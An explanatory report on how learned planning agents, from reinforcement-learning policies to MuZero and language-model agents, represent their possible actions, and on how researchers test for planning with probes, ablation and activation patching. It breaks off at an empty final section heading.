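# How learned planning agents represent and choose among their options

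## What does it mean for a learned agent to plan?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a robot controller, or a language model that operates a computer. Roughly, an agent plans when it chooses an action by working out what could follow from it. Engineers write the planning procedure for some agents by hand. Other agents learn their behaviour as a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts, and nobody specifies how the network should compare courses of action. Whether such an agent plans depends on what training produced and on the definition of planning, which researchers disagree about.

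### States, actions and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent is in a state (such as a board position), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The problem is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, if the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. In the agents this report covers, the policy is usually a neural network.

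A reward measures only what the agent gets at once. The return adds up everything from now on, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent slightly favors getting it sooner. When γ is 0, the agent is "myopic" and pursues only the immediate reward.

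*Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) defines the action value as the return an agent can expect if it takes a given action and follows a particular policy thereafter. The value of an action therefore depends on what the agent does next. For example, a chess opening that is excellent for one player may be poor for another who doesn't know the follow-up.

In ordinary speech, an option is any action or course of action open to the agent at a given moment. Reinforcement-learning researchers also use the word for a packaged behaviour that runs for several steps and that the agent picks as a unit, such as "walk to the door" for a robot whose single actions are small leg movements. Calling this package a "multi-step option" avoids confusion. It consists of a rule for where the behaviour may start, a policy that runs while it lasts, and a rule for when it stops.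 Designers often simplify these rules by letting a multi-step option start anywhere, or by stopping it after a fixed number of steps. In *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of agents that work at several time scales, a high-level policy chooses among multi-step options and single actions together, giving each a probability.

### A decision tree with two steps

A decision tree lays out such choices as a branching diagram. In the trees in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), the nodes are states and the arrows are actions.

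Suppose an agent must choose L or R and then make one more move. L gives a reward of 3 and leads to a state where the two moves give 1 and 0. R gives no immediate reward and leads to a state where the two moves give 10 and 0. The total rewards for the four paths are therefore 4, 3, 10 and 0.

An agent that looks one step ahead compares the immediate rewards, 3 for L and 0 for R, so it takes L and can finish with a total of no more than 4. A planner works backward from the end of the tree. The best remaining move gives a reward of 1 after L and 10 after R. Adding the immediate rewards gives L an action value of 3 + 1 = 4 and R an action value of 0 + 10 = 10, so the planner takes R. Passing values from later states to earlier ones in this way is called backing up. In a longer tree, the planner repeats this step at every level, setting an action's value to its immediate reward plus the discount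 factor γ times the value of the best action in the next state. The calculation above sets γ to 1. With discounting, R is still better when 10γ exceeds 3 + γ, which is true for any γ above one third.

The rule for backing up changes when somebody or something else makes the second move.

| Who makes the second move | Rule for backing up | Value of L | Value of R | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
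| The agent | take the highest value | 4 | 10 | R |
| A fair coin | take the average | 3.5 | 5 | R |
| An opponent who wants the agent's total to be low | take the lowest value | 3 | 0 | L |

The opponent's row is an example of the minimax rule for two-player games such as chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The calculation works back from the end, taking the maximum wherever the agent moves and the minimum wherever the opponent moves. It assumes that the opponent makes no mistakes. If the opponent reliably blunders after R, the agent could get 10 by choosing R, but an agent following minimax takes a guaranteed 3 instead.

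Complete trees are rarely practical. As Kuperwajs and colleagues point out, K options at each of N successive choices produce Kᴺ sequences. Two moves over two steps produce only four sequences, but four moves over ten steps produce 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, and four moves over twenty steps produce more than a trillion.

Practical planners therefore build only part of the tree. They can drop unpromising branches, or stop at some depth and estimate the rest. People seem to do something similar. One model in the review, "plan-until-habit", searches forward a few steps and then relies on values stored from past experience.

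Stored values make planning hard to recognise from behaviour alone. Suppose an agent has gone through the two-step tree a thousand times and has learned that R tends to bring 10 in total. It will now choose R by comparing two remembered numbers, without considering the second move, and its choice will look the same as the planner's.

### Agents with and without a world model

A world model is any part of an agent that predicts what follows from an action. A model-based agent uses its world model to choose actions. A model-free agent learns without one, by adjusting its policy or action values directly in response to rewards.

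The two kinds of agent behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the later payoffs in the tree swap places, so that the 10 now lies behind L. A model-based agent whose model includes the change recalculates, finds that L is worth 13 and R only 1, and takes L on the first attempt. An agent with only stored action values keeps choosing R until enough poor results have lowered R's stored value. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the general trade-off: model-based choice is slow and takes a lot of computation but can find good actions in states the agent has never encountered, while model-free choice is fast but needs earlier experience.

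Psychologists have used an experiment called the two-step task to try to distinguish model-free from model-based learning in people. A participant makes a first choice, which leads by chance to one of several second-stage states, and then a second choice, which may pay money. Suppose that A usually leads to a red room and B to a blue one, but this time A led to the blue room and the participant won there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A, because A came before the reward. A model-based learner switches to B, because B is more likely to lead to the blue room. The original study found that people do a mixture of both. Later work has made this result harder to interpret. Some researchers argue that a sophisticated model-free learner can produce the seemingly model-based pattern, and others that a planner with mistaken beliefs about the task can look model-free.

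The label "model-free" describes how engineers built and trained an agent, but doesn't specify what the network learned to compute. A large enough network might learn to predict the consequences of its actions because doing so earned reward.

### Three conditions for planning

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, observed that many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model. They asked whether a definition should rule out a network because of how it works inside, if that network has learned from examples to imitate a planning procedure almost perfectly. They preferred to judge by behaviour, and proposed that a planning agent should generalise easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has extra time to think.

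These criteria are much more demanding than picking R in a familiar tree, and the extra-time test in particular is hard for a table of remembered values to pass. They still leave room for doubt. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, object that mechanisms other than planning could generate the same behaviour in the environments that researchers have studied. Their own definition concerns what happens inside the agent. A plan, for them, is a sequence of potential future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

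- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

To plan, an agent must form possible plans, evaluate them, and use them to decide how to act. An agent that only stores one number for option L and another for option R forms no plan, even if it chooses well. An agent that commits to the first route it generates, regardless of its quality, evaluates nothing. If a network computes a good route but chooses its actions by an unrelated rule, the route has no influence on its behaviour.

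The stricter definition used in reinforcement learning also requires the agent to consult an explicit world model. MuZero, a game-playing program that runs a tree search over a learned model, plans under either definition. The stricter one excludes every model-free agent, whatever its network has learned to do. It therefore excludes the network that Bush and colleagues examined on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and would also exclude the near-perfect imitator if it had been built without a separate model.

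The strict definition is easy to apply, since one can usually tell from an agent's design whether it qualifies. But it settles by definition a question that experiments could investigate. The looser definition requires only that the agent predict consequences in some way, and it can be hard to tell whether an agent does. A network that has learned to avoid pushing boxes into corners might predict that the box will get stuck, or it might just have acquired a good habit. Bush and colleagues look for signs such as an agent abandoning or improving a bad plan, which seems reasonable, though it takes more interpretation than the other two conditions do.

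Both definitions concern planning at the moment of choice. Agents can also do background planning, in which they use a world model during training to improve their policy and then act without consulting the model. An agent that keeps revising a single plan could satisfy all three conditions, so they don't require a tree.

### How researchers look inside a network

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the memory of an ordinary program, these numbers have no labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the methods for finding out what activations represent and do.

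The simplest method is the linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact from the network's activations. For each possible answer, it computes a weighted sum of the activations, and it predicts the answer with the highest sum. Bush and colleagues used probes to test whether their agent represented its own future route across the puzzle's 8×8 grid. For each square, a probe received the 32 activations at the corresponding position in the network and predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, or "never". With five possible answers, the probe had only 160 weights, which left it little capacity to compute the route itself. The researchers also trained probes on the raw picture of the board, because if those had done equally well, success with the activations would have revealed little about the network.

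Another safeguard is the control task, which trains the probe on random labels. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, much of its accuracy probably comes from its own ability to learn labels, not from what the agent represents. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, is therefore better evidence of what the agent represents than the score on real labels alone.

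A probe only reads. To find out what the activations do, researchers have to change them, and there are several ways of doing so.

Ablation removes part of a network's activity, typically by setting activations to zero or to their average. If the behaviour deteriorates, the missing part was necessary for it. A more selective version, amnesic probing, removes only the information that a probe has found. If w is the probe's weight vector and h is the activation vector, the researcher subtracts from h its component along w. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer in another way.

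Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose a network plays two versions of the two-step tree, one with a payoff of 10 behind R and one with nothing there. A researcher runs the first version, saves the activations that might encode the later payoff, and inserts them while the network plays the second. If the network now picks R, its choice depends on information in those activations. Researchers usually measure the change in a score, such as the network's preference for R over L, between the normal run and the patched one.

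Steering adds a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a network's activations as it runs. The vector can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between average activations in two contrasting situations. A small addition may have no effect, and a very large one can push the activations outside the range in which the network works normally. Bush and colleagues compared their probe vectors with random vectors of similar size to check whether any disturbance would have changed the agent's behaviour.

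Even a clean intervention rarely explains a behaviour fully. Barez and colleagues report that the components a researcher identifies typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. They also warn that steering can work through unintended pathways, so successful steering shows causal influence without revealing the mechanism.

### Represented but not used

The difference between reading an activation and changing it matters because a network can contain information that plays no part in its choices. For example, a small network for the two-step tree could have two activations, *a* and *b*. Activation *a* is the immediate advantage of L, which is 3, and *b* is the later advantage of R, which is 10 − 1 = 9. The network chooses L whenever its output, 1 × *a* + 0 × *b*, is positive. A probe can read the later advantage from *b* with perfect accuracy, but the output is 3, so the network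 takes L. Setting *b* to zero, or patching in a value from another game, does not change the output.

If the output is instead *a* − *b*, the activations are the same as before and the probe is just as accurate, but the output is −6 and the network takes R. Ablating *b* returns the output to 3 and the choice to L. Only the ablation distinguishes the network that uses the later payoff from the one that ignores it.

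Trained networks show the same split between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations belonging to the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a part of the network is irrelevant. Earlier experiments with amnesic probing, summarised in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), also found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the network's task performance relies on the information.

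Sometimes the network does use the information, but the probe has found the wrong direction for it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ways of fitting linear probes, partly on a small test network. Probes fitted with ordinary least squares, the textbook method, predicted the target well, but changing the activations along their directions did not have the expected effect. Penalizing large weights largely fixed this when the researchers set the penalty by how well interventions worked. A failed intervention along a probe's direction therefore does not by itself show that the network ignores the variable, because the direction may be wrong.

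A probe for planning usually tries to predict what the agent will do later, and it can succeed even if the agent does not plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a language model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning, because each number follows from the one before. Similarly, if an agent is walking down a corridor with a single exit, its next ten moves are predictable whether or not it has considered them.

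Causal influence on a later output may not be enough either. When a language model reads "The capital of Texas", its activations may already represent "Austin", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would probably have written "is" in between for any state. Hanna and Ameisen therefore call it planning only when the representation of a later word also shapes the words that lead up to it. For the agent at the start of the two-step tree, the equivalent requirement is that the 10 behind R affects the choice between L and R.

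## How does an agent represent the actions open to it?

In the two-step tree, the options were already labelled L and R. A working agent must represent its possible actions before it can compare them, and its designers usually choose the form of that representation before training begins. That choice rules out some actions, however well the agent learns to plan.

### A slot for every move

The simplest design gives the network one output for each possible action. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, works this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a chess move by the square the piece leaves and one of 73 types of move. That makes 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 outputs, and the network assigns a probability to each.

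| Kind of move | Ways per square | Slots | Slots that some position could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight or diagonal, 1 to 7 squares in 8 directions | 56 | 3,584 | 1,456 |
| Knight's jump | 8 | 512 | 336 |
| Pawn promotion to knight, bishop or rook | 9 | 576 | 66 |
| Total | 73 | 4,672 | 1,858 |

More than half the slots are for impossible moves, such as moving seven squares forward from the far edge of the board. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, leaves these out. Its network has 1,858 outputs, according to *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), one for each move a queen or knight could make from each square, plus the extra promotions.

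Most of the remaining moves are illegal in any given position. AlphaZero has the rules of the game built in, so it can mask illegal moves by setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. If the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives illegal moves the other 0.2, dividing by 0.8 rescales the legal moves to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The layout of the slots seems to matter little. When Silver and colleagues replaced the board-shaped arrangement with a plain list, the final result was almost identical, but training was slightly slower.

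An agent can't represent or choose an action that its network has no output for. AlphaZero's network, for example, has no output for resigning, and in its test matches a separate rule resigned for it when its winning chances fell to 5%. The network does represent a legal move even when it gives that move a probability of 0.0001, and it could come to prefer the move after more training.

### Continuous controls and very large sets

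A robot's joint can apply any force within a range, so its possible actions can't all be listed. Instead, the network usually describes a probability distribution, and the agent draws an action from it. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) use this method for a simulated four-legged "ant" in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. Each action is a set of eight numbers, one for the turning force on each joint, and the network gives the mean and spread of a bell curve for each number.

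A bell curve gives every force some chance of being drawn, but that chance can be tiny. If the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the agent will draw a force above 0.5 about once in 740 tries and essentially never draw eight such forces together. A single bell curve also has only one peak. If an obstacle stands straight ahead and both hard left and hard right are good, the curve can't give both turns a high probability without also giving a high probability to driving straight into the obstacle.

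Some finite sets of actions are far too large to list. A warehouse that orders between 0 and 9 units of each of 36 products has 10³⁶ possible orders. *Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) handles sets of this size with a "proto-action", a point that need not be a valid action, such as 3.4 units of one product and 7.8 of another. The agent samples valid actions near this point, and a second network, the critic, estimates the action value of each so that the agent can take the best.

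As few as 40 samples worked well, and the method beat earlier ones by up to 66%. But the samples cover very few of the possible orders, since letting each of the 36 quantities stay the same or move up or down by one unit already gives 3³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, neighbouring orders. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on training to move the proto-action towards better regions. When choosing, the agent never scores orders far from the proto-action, even excellent ones.

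### Similar actions close together

Searching nearby makes sense for quantities, because ordering five units is much like ordering six, but not for catalogue numbers, where item 41 may be a tent and item 42 a saucepan. An action embedding solves this by giving each action a list of numbers, chosen so that actions with similar effects lie close together. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this makes action values easier to learn, because the agent also learns something about an action's neighbours from experience with that action.

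Suppose a shop's recommendation agent represents a tent as the point (0.9, 0.2), a sleeping bag as (0.8, 0.3) and a saucepan as (0.1, 0.9). Its policy outputs the point (0.8, 0.2). The tent and the sleeping bag are both 0.1 away and the saucepan is 0.99 away, so the agent compares the values of the first two and ignores the third.

Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, used this kind of nearest-neighbour lookup with up to a million actions. Their embeddings came from prior information about the actions. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent learn the embedding as well. They split the policy into a part that picks a point and a part that turns that point into an action. According to Hoppe and colleagues, however, learning a separate representation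 for every action takes a lot of experience.

An agent can miss a good action if the embedding puts it in the wrong place. For example, an agent looking for something to go with a tent won't score a camping stove that is placed among the saucepans. A new product has no position until its embedding is computed.

### Narrowing the list to what is feasible

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for a possibility of action that an environment offers a particular creature. Water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, turned this idea into a definition for reinforcement learning. Each action has an intent, which is the probability distribution over next states that the action is supposed to produce. An action is afforded in a state if the real distribution P lies within a chosen distance ε of the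 intended distribution Q, where

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

and the sum runs over all possible next states x. Suppose a robot intends to move one square left but stays where it is 30% of the time. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so the move counts as afforded if ε is 0.4 but not if ε is 0.2. Against the left wall the robot never moves, the distance is 1, and the move drops out for any ε below 1. Whether the action is a good idea plays no part in this. A coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who ought to be going to bed.

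An agent can learn its affordances, the actions that are feasible in a given state. Khetarpal and colleagues trained a small network on random moves in a square world divided by a wall, to predict whether a move would shift the agent left, right, up or down. The network learned to rule out moves into walls. They then trained world models on feasible moves only and compared them with models trained on all moves. For a leap away from the wall, longer than any in the training data, every model trained on feasible moves made a reasonable prediction, but only one in five of those trained on all moves did. For an equally long leap into the wall, models trained on all moves could predict that the agent would pass through it. The affordance network ruled out that leap, so the models trained on feasible moves were not used to predict its result.

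The best length for an agent's list of possible actions depends on how much experience the agent has. With 25 to 200 recorded journeys through a maze, lists of intermediate length led to the best plans. With more data, longer lists did better. A longer list is less likely to omit the right action, but it requires the agent to predict the results of actions it has barely tried.

The planner treats any action not on its list as impossible, even one that would be useful despite failing at its intent. For example, a robot that walks into a wall stays where it is, which might be useful if a door is about to open. If its only intents are movements, it can't plan to wait this way. The researchers chose the intents in advance, so the planner can't consider actions that serve only intents they left out.

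### Multi-step options

The designs so far all concern a single step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines a multi-step option as ⟨I, π, β⟩. The starting set I contains the states where the option may begin, the internal policy π gives the probability of each action while the option runs, and the stopping rule β gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches a given state.

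For an option called "open the door", the initiation set I contains the states with a door present, the policy π has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination probability β becomes 1 once the door is open. A single action fits the same definition, with a β that always equals 1. A planner can therefore compare single actions and multi-step options directly.

If a robot can move north, south, east or west, and its charger is 12 moves away through three rooms, a tree of single moves has 4¹², or 16,777,216, paths. Suppose the robot also has two multi-step options in each room, "go to the left door" and "go to the right door", each of which takes four moves. Each option can start from any square in the room (the set I), follows a policy π that steps towards the door, and ends when it gets there (β is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere). With these options, three choices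 cover the same 12 moves, and the tree has 2³, or 8, paths.

Backing up works as before, except that the discount has to count the moves inside each option:

value of an option = discounted rewards while it runs + γᵏ × value of the state where it stops

where k is the number of moves it took. Let the charger give a reward of 10 on the twelfth move, with γ = 0.9. The last option is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, the one before it 0.9⁴ × 7.29 = 4.78, and the first 0.9⁴ × 4.78 = 3.14. Discounting the reward over single moves gives the same answer, since 0.9¹¹ × 10 is also 3.14, but the planner needed three backups instead of twelve.

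With only the two door options, the robot can no longer plan to stop at a table in the middle of a room. Keeping the four single moves as well makes the table reachable, but a full tree 12 decisions deep then has 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, paths, far more than the original tree. Multi-step options save work only if the planner finds a good plan at a shallow depth. Sutton and colleagues also showed that an agent can do better than planned if it may interrupt an option partway through.

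In many systems, people design multi-step options or extract them from expert demonstrations. In *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a game-playing agent learns its own options and uses each one as a single branch of its search tree.

### Multi-step options inside a sequence model

Kobayashi and colleagues found something like multi-step options in networks that had not been given any. The networks were autoregressive models, which predict the next item in a sequence from everything before it, as most language models do. They were trained on recordings of expert agents visiting coloured squares in a set order, some on a simple grid and some with the ant's body. The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards or labels for the colour the expert was heading towards.

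Linear probes could partly predict the expert's current subgoal from the activations. On the grid, where each subgoal was a pair of colours, accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of a six-layer network. The probes detect an estimate of where the expert is going, which need not be the network's own goal. The researchers therefore also intervened on the activations, training a matrix U for each subgoal that changes the activations e to e + Ue. Switching these matrices on in the right order made the network complete longer journeys with new combinations of subgoals, without retraining. The intervention worked best in the middle layers.

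That experiment used the correct subgoal labels. The researchers next added a second network, a "metacontroller", which had to discover both the adjustments and their timing. At each step t it proposes a new code z̃ and mixes it with the previous one:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

The code determines the matrix U. When βₜ is 0 the old code remains, and when βₜ is 1 the new one replaces it. The original network stayed frozen during this training. The metacontroller received the whole recording, including the future, but was penalized for the amount of information it passed on.

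The metacontroller learned to keep βₜ close to 0 or 1, and it switched when the expert changed subgoal. In the terms of Sutton and colleagues, the code selects an internal policy and β acts as the stopping rule. The metacontroller can apply any code anywhere, so there is no separate starting set. Pretraining was essential. When the researchers trained both networks together, the system for most settings switched only once, at the start.

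To check what the codes meant, the researchers took codes that had been active when the ant reached a certain colour and inserted them into new situations. Inserting a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never appeared in succession in the training data, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes influence where the ant goes, but even with the "go to blue" code inserted, it missed blue in nearly two thirds of attempts.

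The gap with ordinary reinforcement learning was much larger. The grid task required 12 colours in order, made up of six familiar pairs. The training data contained none of the joins between one pair and the next, and the only reward was a 1 at the very end. Sampling single actions from the pretrained network succeeded about once in a million attempts. In "internal RL", a new policy chose codes for the frozen network instead of single actions, and it reached a high success rate with both the grid and the ant. GRPO, a method commonly used to fine-tune language models, got too few rewards to learn within a million episodes. CompILE, an older method for learning multi-step options, also failed to learn in that many episodes.

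Choosing codes makes it easier to find the reward by chance. If each code led reliably to one of the four pairs, random choices would get six in a row right once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. Better exploration can't be the whole reason choosing codes helps, because a version that picked a new code at every step also started with a fairly high success rate but failed to improve on it. Holding a code for many steps leaves fewer decisions to credit or blame when the reward comes.

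Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their setting was tightly controlled, and the tasks were made of exactly the kind of reusable pieces that the method is designed to find. The agent can put familiar journeys in a new order, but it probably has no code for a behaviour that no expert demonstrated.

### Menus and composed text

Language-model agents browse websites, call software tools and operate graphical interfaces. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes all three in its survey of agents' world models. Such an agent chooses some of its actions from a list, such as the links on a page or the tools its developer has supplied. It has to write the rest, such as the query for a search tool, the text of an email or a command for a command line.

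When choosing a single token (a word or piece of a word), a language model works like AlphaZero, with one output for each token in a fixed vocabulary. But useful actions are many tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands of 20 tokens. The model gives nearly all of them a negligible probability, so it can realistically consider only the few it is likely to write.

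A developer can first ask the model for a short list of candidate actions. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues tested this in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), using a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. The arm had ready-made skills for picking up and placing blocks. Language models listed feasible actions and predicted their results, and a small search explored only the listed actions. For comparison, they ran the same search without the list.

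With three blocks, the search without a list never found a reward in its four simulations, and the arm failed to finish within ten steps. With the list, the search typically found a reward within three simulations, and the arm finished in five steps. With a perfect list, generated by a program, the arm finished in two steps. With seven blocks, the average reward rose from −0.84 to 0.21. These are averages over only four runs, and the list didn't save computation in the three-block test, which took 43 calls to the language model with the list and 40 without it.

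Searching only a short list of actions can help much more in longer tasks. If only one sequence of L actions solves a task, random search needs nᴸ attempts on average when it chooses from all n possible actions, but kᴸ when it chooses from a list of k. With 100 possible actions, a list of 5 and a sequence of 4, the average falls from 100 million attempts to 625. However, if the list is missing any of the four necessary actions, the search never succeeds.

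Khetarpal and colleagues' remedy is to pick an unlisted action with a small probability. If that probability is 0.1, shared equally among the 95 unlisted actions, a solution with three listed actions and one unlisted action takes about 163,000 attempts on average. The remedy modestly increases the average for a solution made entirely of listed actions, from 625 attempts to about 950.

This remedy needs a complete list of possible actions from which to draw the missing ones. The robot arm has such a list, but an agent that writes its own commands does not. If its only tools are a search engine and a page reader, it can't send an email. With a command line, it could write a short program to send one, if it generates that option.

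## How do agents with a built-in search weigh their options?

An agent with a list of possible actions still has to decide which ones to examine and for how long. In an agent with a built-in search, a fixed procedure makes this decision using numbers that the agent learns in training. The best-known example is MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2019. Unlike its predecessor AlphaZero, MuZero is not given the rules of the game, so it learns a world model and runs a tree search in that model.

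### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divided MuZero's network into three functions:

- The representation function *h* turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that stands for the present situation. In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions. In Atari video games, they are the last 32 frames and actions.
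- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, which estimates the return from that state onward.

In the two-step tree, *h* would encode the starting state. Given the action L, *g* should predict a reward of 3 and a new hidden state, and *f* should estimate that state's value as 1, the best payoff still available. The sum, 4, is the correct action value of L. A good value estimate therefore lets the program evaluate L without examining the second move.

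### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Value estimates are rarely accurate enough to rely on without looking further ahead, so MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one node to a decision tree each round. Older versions of this search evaluated each new node by playing random moves from it, but MuZero uses a value estimate instead. It runs 800 rounds, or "simulations", for each move in board games and 50 in Atari.

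**Select.** Starting from the present state, the program follows the action with the highest score until it reaches an action it has not tried:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) × c(s)

c(s) = c₁ + ln[(N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂]

Here s is a hidden state and a is a possible action. Q(s, a) is the average return from earlier rounds that took a from s, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(s, a) is the action's prior probability from the prediction function. N(s, a) is the number of earlier rounds that took a from s, and N(s) is the sum of these counts over all actions. The constants c₁ and c₂ are 1.25 and 19,652, so c(s) rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 rounds.

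The first term favors actions that have worked well so far. The second favors actions with a high prior, and shrinks for each action as the program tries it more often.

In the expansion step, the dynamics function predicts the reward for the untried action and the hidden state that follows. The program adds that state to the tree.

**Evaluate.** The prediction function gives the new state a value v and gives each action from it a prior probability.

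**Back up.** The program returns along the path to the start. For each action on the path, it adds up the discounted rewards from there to the new state, plus the discounted value v. It then includes this total, G, in the action's average and adds 1 to its count:

new Q = (N × Q + G) / (N + 1)

Suppose that on its first round through R in the two-step tree, MuZero estimates the next state's value at 6. With no immediate reward and no discounting, Q(R) is 6. On the next round through R, MuZero tries the move worth 10, so G is 10 and Q(R) becomes (6 + 10) / 2 = 8. (These are raw returns, which MuZero would rescale before using the selection formula.) The backing-up rule described earlier takes the highest value, but MuZero averages the returns. Since later rounds mostly follow the better move, the average approaches 10.

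After the last round, the program chooses each move with probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the move's visit count and T is a "temperature" setting. If one move has 500 visits and another has 300, the first has a 62.5% chance of being chosen when T is 1 and an 88.5% chance when T is 0.25. Visit counts are a safer guide than averages because a single overoptimistic estimate can give a rarely visited move a high average.

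### How a good move can go unexamined

Suppose a player has three legal moves, and the prediction function gives them prior probabilities of 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. Values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After 100 rounds, the scores might be as follows.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.124 | 0.624 |
| B | 0.299 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.721 |
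| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The next round goes to B. Suppose C wins the game, and the prediction function would predict the win if it evaluated the position after C. One visit would raise C's score above 1, and C would get most of the remaining rounds. But MuZero starts every unvisited action with a Q of 0, which here is as bad as a certain loss. If the averages for A and B stay where they are, C will get its first visit only after more than 50,000 rounds.

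The search would never examine C even if all three moves had the same Q throughout. The factors √N(s) and c(s) would then not affect which move scored highest, so the search would not choose C until both 0.70 / (1 + N(A)) and 0.299 / (1 + N(B)) had fallen to 0.001 or less. That would take 699 visits to A and 298 to B, or 997 in total, but the search stops at 800.

If one search gives a move few or no visits, later searches can become less likely to visit it, because MuZero trains its policy to match the visit counts. A move with no visits gets a target probability of zero. In board games, MuZero counteracts this during training by adding random noise to the priors at the start of the search, so C might get an occasional visit. If the result is good, C's prior can rise.

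### Why the hidden states need not resemble the board

To train its three functions, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play and runs its dynamics function five steps forward, using the actions the agent took. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted policies with the search's visit counts, and the predicted values with what happened later, which in board games is the final result. It never compares a hidden state with the real board during training.

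Schrittwieser and colleagues aimed for value equivalence, which means that a sequence of actions starting from the same real state should bring the same total reward in the model as in reality. A model of the two-step tree could represent the state after L by the number 17 and the state after R by −4, as long as it predicted the right payoffs. It could also give two different-looking situations the same hidden state if the difference had no effect on future rewards.

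This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceed it at Go. MuZero also beat R2D2, the leading model-free agent at the time, in 42 of 57 Atari games.

A model can be value-equivalent for some policies and not for others. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that optimal planning is guaranteed if the model is right about every deterministic policy, meaning every rule that picks one action in each state. Suppose an agent always takes L in the two-step tree. A model that correctly predicts the payoffs after L is value-equivalent for this agent's policy, even if it predicts only zeros after R. A search using that model would never find the 10.

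In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network, a decoder, to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. For 9×9 Go and Gomoku, in which a player wins by placing five stones in a row, the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurry after 20. Small moving objects in Atari games, such as the ball in Breakout, often blurred or disappeared. The decoder influenced training, so the hidden states of an ordinary MuZero may contain less of the picture, though playing strength was similar with and without the decoder.

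The search trees also contained impossible positions. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the first step, where it can check them against the real game. In one Gomoku tree, the search placed a stone on an occupied point, and in another branch White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The second mistake did little harm, because the model still valued the position as a win for Black. On average, the model's values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game.

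### What the search contributed

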